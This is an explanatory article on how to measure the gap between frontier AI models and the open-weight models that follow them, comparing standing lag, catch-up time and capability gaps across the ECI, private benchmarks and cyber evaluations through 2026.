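# Matching a past frontier AI model versus closing the gap to the moving frontier

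## What is the difference between matching a past model and closing the gap?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) release new models every few weeks or months, and commentators usually express the gap between them in time, saying that one company or country is "six months behind" another. The phrase covers two different situations. Suppose a developer releases a model exactly as capable as the world's best model of six months ago, and on the same day the leading developer releases a better one. The first developer has taken six months to match a past model, but it has not closed the gap, because the model it matched is no longer the best.

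Something close to this happened in April 2026. On the 20th the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on a capability scale that the research group Epoch AI maintains. That was slightly above the 150 of GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI had released the previous August. But by then OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, so Kimi K2.6 started life about 6 points down. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the distance was nearly 8 points. Kimi K2.6 itself had not changed at all. (The uncertainty ranges around these scores are some ten points wide, so the decimals deserve little weight.)

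### Weights, frontier and the ECI scale

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and alter it by training it further. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of open models, lists weights, training data and code as the main components of an advanced model. It adds that developers who describe a release as "open" have often published only the weights. A more exact term for a model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. With a closed model, the public can only send requests through an interface that the developer controls.

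The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. The leader is the company or country at the frontier, and a follower is any company or country behind it. The leader can change over time. Most published comparisons set closed models against open-weight ones, or the United States against China, and the two overlap considerably because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested models on cyber tasks since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most capable have consistently been closed.

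The *public* frontier includes only released models, but developers use their own models before releasing them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) points out that staff at Anthropic, another leading American developer, had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though that version may not have been identical to the one Anthropic launched on 7 April. A lag measured from the launch date leaves out those six weeks.

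Judging whether one model matches another requires a common scale. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, works poorly over long periods because strong models all end up scoring near 100%, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to avoid this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, which is possible because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which resembles one that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams.

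It works like this. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Epoch estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together, looking for the values that best account for the scores that models actually got. The slope governs how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4: ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, whose slope is much shallower.

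The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scaled the other scores accordingly, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, a 5-point difference corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. By that rule of thumb, a gap of 8 points is about a threefold difference in task length.

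When a gap is measured in ECI points, equal differences in points may not mean equal differences in capability. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing of ECI points comes from the statistical model, and a different model could space them differently.

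A single number also averages over very different skills. scaling01 reports that in July 2026 Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 was at the frontier in optimizing code for graphics processors, but trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A model can therefore match another's overall ECI score and still trail it on a particular task.

### One gap and two lags

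A graph with dates along the bottom and ECI points up the side would show two rising lines, the leader's above the follower's.

The **capability gap** is the difference in capability between leader and follower on one date. On a graph of capability over time, it is the vertical distance from the follower's position up to the leader's line. It is measured in points rather than months, or sometimes in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

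If you instead move straight left from the follower's position today, you meet the leader's line at the earlier date when the leader was at the same level. The number of months between that date and today is the **standing lag**.

A model's **catch-up time** is the number of months from its first appearance until the follower first equals it. On the graph, this is the horizontal distance from the leader's line, at the date the model first appeared, to the point where the follower's line reaches the same height.

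The distinction is much older than the current race in AI. In *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, the economist Sicherl (1999) contrasted the "static difference" between two countries at one date with the "time distance" between them, meaning how far apart in time they reach the same level. He split time distance into backward-looking and forward-looking versions, and argued that static difference and time distance can leave very different impressions of the same data.

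*Gender Differences in Life Expectancy in the EU* (Sicherl, 2013) reports that women in the European Union in 2010 could expect to live 5.9 years longer than men, a difference of less than 8%. But women had already reached the men's 2010 figure in 1983, so men were 27 years behind. Because life expectancy rises slowly, a small gap in level means a very long gap in time. AI, by contrast, improves so quickly that a follower can be only a few months behind and still be a whole generation of models behind.

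In practice, progress comes in steps because models are released one at a time. A follower's score will generally land between two of the leader's steps, so the standing lag is a range. Kimi K2.6 scored between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, so it was between 5 and 8.5 months behind on release. Another method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines through the steps and measure the lag between the lines. This makes trends easier to see but smooths over any sudden break.

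One advantage of the lags over the gap is that they depend only on when each side passed a given level, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change them. If the ECI's points are unevenly spaced, as the comparison with IQ suggests they might be, a gap of 8 points is somewhat hard to interpret, but the uneven spacing doesn't affect a lag of five months at a given level.

### The arithmetic of steady progress

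If progress is linear, the calculation takes two divisions. G is the capability gap, g is the leader's rate of progress, and h is the follower's rate, with both rates in points per year.

- **Standing lag = G/g.** Going back in time along the leader's line, the leader loses g points for every year. It has lost G points, and so is level with today's follower, after G/g years.
- **Time to reach today's frontier = G/h.** The follower has G points to climb, and it climbs h of them a year.

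If the gap G is 8 points, the frontier gains g = 24 points a year, and the follower gains h = 16, the standing lag is 8/24 of a year, or four months. The follower needs 8/16 of a year, or six months, to reach today's frontier. So it is correct to describe the same follower, on the same day, as both "four months behind" and "six months away".

These round numbers are close to real estimates. Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 at 8 points, or four months, which implies that the frontier was moving at about 24 points a year. The trend lines that scaling01 fitted in July rise by 25 points a year for Anthropic and 16.2 for the Chinese developer Z.ai.

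The standing lag depends on how fast the leader moved in the past, which is on record. Estimating the time to reach today's frontier requires forecasting how fast the follower will move.

If the frontier model is new, G/h is also its catch-up time. If the model is already a few months old, its age must be added. Kimi K3 provides a reasonable check. By scaling01's estimates, it stood at about 155.5 in mid-July 2026, about 5.5 points below Mythos Preview, which had been released a little over three months earlier. At Moonshot's fitted pace of 13.8 points a year, 5.5 points take just under five months, so the catch-up time should be about eight months. scaling01 gets 8.6 months directly from the fitted trend. Kimi K3's standing lag on the same day was only about five months.

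### How the two lags are related

Suppose a follower releases a model in June that matches one the leader released in January. The five months between the releases are both the January model's catch-up time and the follower's standing lag in June. The only difference is that catch-up time is recorded at the start of the interval and standing lag at the end.

The blog post *how far behind are open models* gives a real example. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reached several of the same benchmark scores, 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. That interval is both how long o1-preview stayed unmatched after its release and how far behind the best open model was in January.

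The post assigns such intervals to the later date because the catch-up time for the leader's newest models is unknown until a follower matches them. An average over only the models already matched would leave out the rest, including those that may take longest to match. The standing lag can be measured without forecasting when those models will be matched, so most published figures report it, even when readers had the forward-looking question in mind.

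The identity runs through the worked example too. Let the leader start at 158 points and the follower at 150, and keep both speeds fixed:

| Month | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Standing lag | Time to reach that day's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 150 | 8 points | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 170 | 158 | 12 points | 6 months | 9 months |
| 15 | 188 | 170 | 18 points | 9 months | 13.5 months |

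The last figure in each row is the standing lag in the next row. In month 0, the follower needs six months to reach the frontier's 158 points. It reaches 158 in month 6, so its standing lag is then six months. By that time the frontier is at 170, which the follower needs another nine months to reach, so its standing lag in month 15 is nine months.

If the leader and follower moved at the same steady speed, the rows would not drift like this. With g and h both at 24, the standing lag and the catch-up time would both be four months, this year and next. The two numbers differ on a given date only when the speeds differ or one of them changes.

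Suppose the follower in the table doubles its speed in month 0, from 16 points a year to 32. The time it needs to reach today's frontier immediately drops from six months to three. Its standing lag that day is still four months, because the lag depends on the follower's current level and the leader's past progress. A change in the leader's speed affects the capability gap straight away, but it affects the standing lag only once the follower reaches the levels that the leader passed at its new pace.

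When a follower slows down, its standing lag soon grows. If it stops altogether, the lag grows by a month every month, whatever the leader does. Sicherl found a case close to this in the spread of the early internet. At the end of 1996, Slovenia had about 70 internet hosts per 10,000 people and Finland, the leader, had 612, or 8.8 times as many. Slovenia was then just under three years behind. Its growth slowed sharply after the middle of 1997. By August 1999, Slovenia had 116 hosts per 10,000 people and Finland had 931, or 8.0 times as many. Slovenia had gained a little ground in relative terms, but its lag had grown to nearly five years.

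A theft of model weights would also make the two lags differ. On the graph, it would appear as a vertical jump in the follower's line. On the day the follower obtains the leader's newest model, its standing lag falls to the age of that model, which may be only weeks. The jump does not determine how long the follower will then need to equal the leader's *next* model.

A thief who steals a model's weights once gets one fixed model, while the leader keeps advancing. Is the theft worth the months it saves the thief in matching that model, or does its value depend on how far the thief is from the moving frontier?

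## How quickly do followers match frontier models, and is the gap shrinking?

Stealing a model saves a follower the time it would otherwise have needed to match that model. Several groups measured this time during 2026, and most of their results fall between three and eight months. They agree much less on whether the gap is shrinking. Followers are catching up on some scales but have been falling further behind on others since early 2025, and much of the disagreement comes from which tests each group used.

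### Epoch AI's day-by-day count

Epoch AI's figure of four months is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far, finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better, and counts the days since.

The measured lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch repeatedly draws random samples of its benchmark scores, with repeats allowed, and refits the whole index to each one. Epoch treats an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it scores higher than the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, even if it scores lower in the other 95%. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

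For early 2026, the stricter figure of six months is probably the better estimate of how long an open-weight model took to equal a closed one, because it fits better with the size of the gap. Epoch put the gap at 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Eight points in four months would mean the frontier was rising by 24 points a year, and it has not risen that fast. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 141.6 in January 2025 and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, a rise of just under 15 points a year. At 15 points a year, 8 points take 6.4 months. Epoch illustrates an 8-point gap with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The trend that scaling01 fitted has Anthropic gaining 25 points a year, but that depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, and without that model the pace drops to 18.1.

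Both averages smooth out a lag that grows until a follower passes another frontier model, then drops suddenly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January with a score of 148.2, above Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released the previous July, but below GPT-5. Its lag that day, measured from the eve of GPT-5's release, was a little under six months. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, missed GPT-5's score by less than a tenth of a point on 7 April, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April. By then the lag had grown to more than eight months, and it dropped overnight to five. Measurements taken on the day of a big open-weight release, when most people get curious, therefore show the follower at its best.

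An earlier study by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. Together, the two studies are only thin evidence that the gap is slowly widening, because the first averages over nearly three years and the second over five months, and 7 points lies inside the second study's confidence interval. Gaps in points are also not comparable between editions of the index. In October, Epoch compared the 7-point gap to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, with o3 at about 144. By May, Epoch had refitted the index, o3 stood at 147.3, and the same two models were less than 3 points apart. The two studies are fairly strong evidence that the lag on the ECI did not fall between them.

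### Matching the first model of an era

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a result much more favorable to open models. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models, and agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Cloutier and colleagues argue that a benchmark is only useful in the era that produced it, so they used a different set of benchmarks for each era. For the first era, for example, they used four tests, covering school mathematics, short programs, trivia and general knowledge. They scaled the scores on each test so that the best was 100, then averaged the tests with equal weights. Finally, they measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

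| Era | First leading closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Time taken | Average interval between frontier releases | Frontier releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

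The 17-month figure follows from the finding that the time taken halved with each era. The last column is the time taken divided by the average interval between releases.

This method measures the time from one closed model's release until an open-weight model reaches its score, so nothing the leaders do in between affects the result. If OpenAI and Anthropic had released ten models after Opus 4.5, or none at all, Kimi K2.6 would still have taken 4.8 months to match it. They released a new model every 51 days on average. There were about two frontier releases during the 8.5 months DeepSeek needed to match o1-preview, and about three during Moonshot's 4.8 months. By this count the followers did not gain on the frontier, though the count is crude because some releases are bigger advances than others.

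The lag in months can shrink while the capability gap stays the same, because the frontier is moving faster. If the leader improves twice as fast, a follower half as many months behind is still just as far behind in capability. ECI scores give a rough check. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 5 points below OpenAI's o3 at its release in May 2025, and Kimi K2.6 was 6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro eleven months later. The difference between those two gaps is within the uncertainty of the scores.

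The halving is also rather sensitive to the choice of target and tests. Cloutier and colleagues start the third era with Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a few weeks later, did better on their tests. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, a much smaller drop from the second era's 8.5 months. That 8.5 months in turn depends on the tests used. The original DeepSeek R1 had matched o1-preview on several individual benchmarks after 4.3 months, but it was still 12 points short on the SemiAnalysis composite, so the lag was measured to the release of the updated version in May. If the second era's lag were taken as 4.3 months, the third era would show no fall.

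On the ECI, the lag grew instead. R1-0528 narrowly passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet when that model was three months old, while the latest frontier-setting model that Kimi K2.6 passed, GPT-5, was 8.5 months old. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but so are three eras. Cloutier and colleagues themselves describe the gap as moving in cycles, in which a leading developer jumps ahead with a new method and the others then work out how to copy it. Followers could copy each jump faster than the last while leaders keep making new ones.

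### Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview

scaling01's July 2026 analysis of Kimi K3 placed the model between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, for a standing lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The smooth trend lines for the US and China were 6.1 months apart.

Looking forward, the blogger asked when a Chinese model would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April. The answer depends on whose pace one extends:

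| Trend extended | Predicted match | Catch-up time | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months | 6.6 to 12.5 |
| Best Chinese model from any developer | 7 March 2027 | 11 months | 8.7 to 14.4 |

The target score for Mythos Preview is an estimate. Anthropic published the model's score only on its own variant of the index, and scaling01 converted this to about 161 on Epoch's version, with a range of 158 to 166. The ranges in the table assume a target of exactly 161, so they understate the uncertainty.

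By early December the first two dates were only weeks away, and there is reasonable evidence that followers had already matched Claude Fable 5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind, which correspond to the frontier on 1 September and 9 June. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so on this measure Ergo was about level with Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with something newer.

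Fable 5 is a good stand-in for Mythos Preview. Its ECI score is 160, against an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview, and scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model that Anthropic distilled from Mythos Preview by training it on the larger model's outputs. If so, followers matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview no more than eight months after its launch. That would be slightly faster than the forecast for Moonshot and much faster than the national trend.

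This is an inference from dates on a different scale, so it doesn't settle the matter. Whether one model has matched another can depend heavily on the scale used. By August, when Fable 5 was barely two months old, Kimi K3 had already beaten it on the SemiAnalysis composite, but the ECI put Kimi K3 more than 4 points below Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues, whose composite ranked Kimi K3 higher, say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

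### An index that was heading for zero

The best case that the gap is closing rests on the Intelligence Index of the company Artificial Analysis, which averages a set of benchmarks with fixed weights. In June 2026, Dborin (2026) used the index to plot the standing lag of open-weight models in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin found that the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024 and extended the line to zero, which gave the somewhat tongue-in-cheek prediction in the title.

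Dborin did not believe this result. In the same post, Dborin repeated the analysis on all 18 separate benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis publishes results, and found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding. scaling01 similarly objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index's weight, and treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

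Followers narrowed the gap on this index over the summer. In mid-June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51, compared with 60 for the leader, Fable 5. A month later, Kimi K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months by scaling01's count, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI for the same model on the same day. On 1 September, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open models, but it also wrote that the gap "resets every release cycle".

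The gap did reset, going from nine points to three and then to 11 or 12 within half a year. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on the Intelligence Index in early December, the week Dborin's line reached zero. Some of this may reflect Artificial Analysis's revisions to the index, but the blogger scaling01 had expected something like it. In July, scaling01 guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back finished models of a larger generation, and that talk of catching up would stop once they were released.

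Mozilla also finds evidence of convergence in METR's time horizons. It estimates that open-weight models reach a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones, and that their time horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. These figures imply that open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held. But this is the same kind of straight-line extrapolation that produced the 3 December date, and Mozilla still found a five-point gap on Epoch's index.

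### Tests that developers cannot see

Anyone can train a model on a public benchmark, or on tasks that closely resemble it. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for because their questions aren't published, and open-weight models do noticeably worse on them.

The clearest case is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested in April. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected and reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both then about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which includes non-public tests, it was on a par with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to the suite before it saw any results, so it could not have used them to pick tests that made DeepSeek look bad.

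CAISI's method resembles the ECI, but it works on single tasks rather than whole benchmarks and has no slopes, so a model's odds of success depend only on its capability and the task's difficulty. CAISI converts the result to a scale like chess ratings, where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

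Individual tests show where the difference comes from. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. The gap is smaller on GPQA-Diamond partly because strong models already score near the maximum. But it is also smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test with more room for improvement, where they scored 74% and 81%.

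CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern in the next leading open-weight model. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were among the newest closed models. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. Overall, CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 appeared in June. That gap is smaller than the eight months found in April, but the two figures are for different models, and CAISI had partly changed its test suites in between. In November 2025, CAISI had similarly judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model at that point but still behind the leading American ones, though it didn't give the gap in months.

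The blog post that timed DeepSeek's R1 against o1-preview has the broadest comparison, with 17 benchmarks and about 110 measurements. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. By mid-2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, which makes the shared trend somewhat more credible.

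The lags measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some of these tests are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI testers have to send the questions through the closed developers' own servers. This exposure could raise the closed models' scores and so lengthen the measured lag. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still measured a lag of eight months.

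Developers of closed models train for benchmarks too. But they have more paying customers to learn from, and real work, which nobody can rehearse, probably resembles the private tests more than the public ones.

### Cyber capability

Governments have paid particular attention to how well models find and exploit software flaws, and the measured lag in this area has shrunk. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

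The two ends of the range come from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer exercises, in which a model must get through a simulated company network by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the networks than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also notes that a model can stall on the networks because it can't sustain a long task, as well as because it lacks hacking skill. CAISI independently arrived at the four-month figure, rating GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6.

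All these comparisons measure followers against models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3 was the first test of this, and it fell well short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Another test asks models to build working attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any.

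By Z.ai's own account, its next model, GLM-5.3, closed a good part of that distance. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. At exploiting them, on the same Chrome test that Kimi K3 failed, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on that test. The two set-ups may well not be comparable, but if they are, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview about four months after Mythos Preview launched, when Anthropic already had a model that scored some 20 points higher.

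A less favorable, independent measurement comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which scored GLM-5.3 on a version of the ECI that Epoch built from cyber benchmarks. The model matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Because GLM-5.3 debuted in August, that places it below Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, dates the result to 16 October. The list also reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in September on a test of whether models can follow photographs of furniture assembly.

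AISI's July estimate of the cyber lag (4 to 7 months) and Epoch's October estimate (6 to 7 months) came from different tests on different models, so the difference between them doesn't show that the lag has started growing again. AISI's own estimates are comparable with each other, and their fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is the best evidence in any single field that the standing lag has shortened. That series ends just before the April jumps would have shown up.

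### Models that nobody outside has tested

Every figure so far compares release dates, but developers finish models before they release them. The measured lag is the time between the two models' completion, plus the follower's delay before release, minus the leader's. These delays cancel if they are equally long, but if the leader waits longer, the measured lag understates its lead.

Leading developers seem to wait longer than followers between finishing a model and releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and that if Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, it had the technology for 114 days before the public could use it in Fable 5. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work after announcing the model. If a follower releases its model two weeks after finishing it and the leader waits 114 days,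 the follower is 100 days further behind than the release dates suggest. scaling01 guesses that the correction is smaller, about a month, to account for American developers' more thorough safety tests. The delay matters for theft because a finished model's weights can be stolen from the developer's computers before its release.

The delay cannot easily explain the shorter catch-up times. If leaders held models back for longer, followers would appear to speed up even if they hadn't, but in the cases that Cloutier and colleagues cite, the leader's delay shrank from 218 days to 114.

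The scores also don't reflect what a model costs to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. scaling01 argues that when a larger Chinese model matches a smaller American one, the result overstates the follower's progress, because the larger model needs more hardware for each copy. But on tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. This doesn't necessarily contradict scaling01's argument, since a low price may reflect a thin profit margin as well as an efficient model.

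### What holds on every scale

Put next to each other, the standing lags for 2026 look like this:

| Measurement | What it covers | Standing lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | ECI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Five fields, some private tests | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2, June | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, June | Overall, and cyber alone | 6 and 4 months |
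| AISI, July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3, July | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3, July | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Mozilla, September | Time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3, October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | Earlier frontier scores | 3.1 months |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, but all of them are well under a year. The private benchmarks, which are the harshest test, give 8 to 10 months. Mythos Preview, one of the largest jumps on record, seems to have stayed unmatched for about eight months. A developer that builds a frontier model can expect somebody to publish the weights of an equally capable one within a year.

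None of the lags in the table is zero. Followers have overtaken the leader on particular skills, and Kimi K3 passed Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite of agent tasks. On the broader scales, followers have come close only for a few weeks at a time, just after releasing a strong model and before the leader released its next one.

Whether the time lag is shrinking depends on the method. In AISI's cyber tests and the SemiAnalysis eras, followers match the leader faster than they used to. The lag is roughly flat on the ECI and Dborin's 18 benchmarks, and it has grown since January 2025 in the comparison of public and private benchmarks. The evidence on the capability gap is less mixed. Epoch's average gap of 8 points in early 2026 is no smaller than its average for the years before, and the sharp narrowing on the Intelligence Index over the summer had disappeared by December.

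## Why can a follower match every model and still stay behind?

The improvements that let a follower cheaply reproduce last year's best model also help the leader build a better one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) bases a simple economic model on this fact.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper chips let a developer buy more computation ("compute") per dollar, and better algorithms let it train a better model with the same compute. Pilz and colleagues combine the two into "compute efficiency", which can rise very fast. Training a program to label photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021.

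Rising efficiency has an **access effect**, which is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it, and a **performance effect**, which is that a given budget buys a better model than before. As long as everyone shares the improvement, the same efficiency gain that makes a given level of performance cheaper for a follower also lets the leader build a better model on the same budget.

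The paper illustrates this with a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model that has some "Capability X". As efficiency rises, the large company becomes able to train one. Later the smaller company can too, but by then the large one is well past X. Eventually the individual can also afford X, but the large company is still ahead of the smaller one, which is still ahead of the individual.

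This example assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers have the same algorithms and pay the same prices for chips, and that they have only the capabilities of models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Leaders' budgets have grown fastest. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 but almost nothing about the design of GPT-4. Both changes widen the gap. The third assumption fails when a leader publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, which helps followers because they get the capability without paying to train the model.

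### When the gap would really close

In this model, followers catch up for good if useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer has hardly any room left to do better. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed list of commands and wouldn't improve by recognizing rare words better. Near a ceiling, further efficiency barely improves the leader's performance, while the followers' performance keeps improving.

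Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models are subject to something similar. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They measure performance by loss, which is the model's error in predicting text, and use a published formula for how loss falls as effective compute C increases:

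loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Neither developer can get below 1.7. The difference between them grows at first, then shrinks towards zero as both approach 1.7. With these numbers, it peaks a little over three years after the small budget was state of the art. Under an older version of the formula, which has a smaller exponent, the peak comes at about ten years.

The floor exists because a model can learn only so much about predicting human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by trial and error. These models can acquire skills that no human text contains, and much recent progress has come from this kind of training.

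*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers and two colleagues, shows that the conclusion depends on the choice of scale. It proves that on any scale with a maximum, the gap eventually vanishes, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster than the follower's. On a scale without a maximum, the gap vanishes only if scores rise extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

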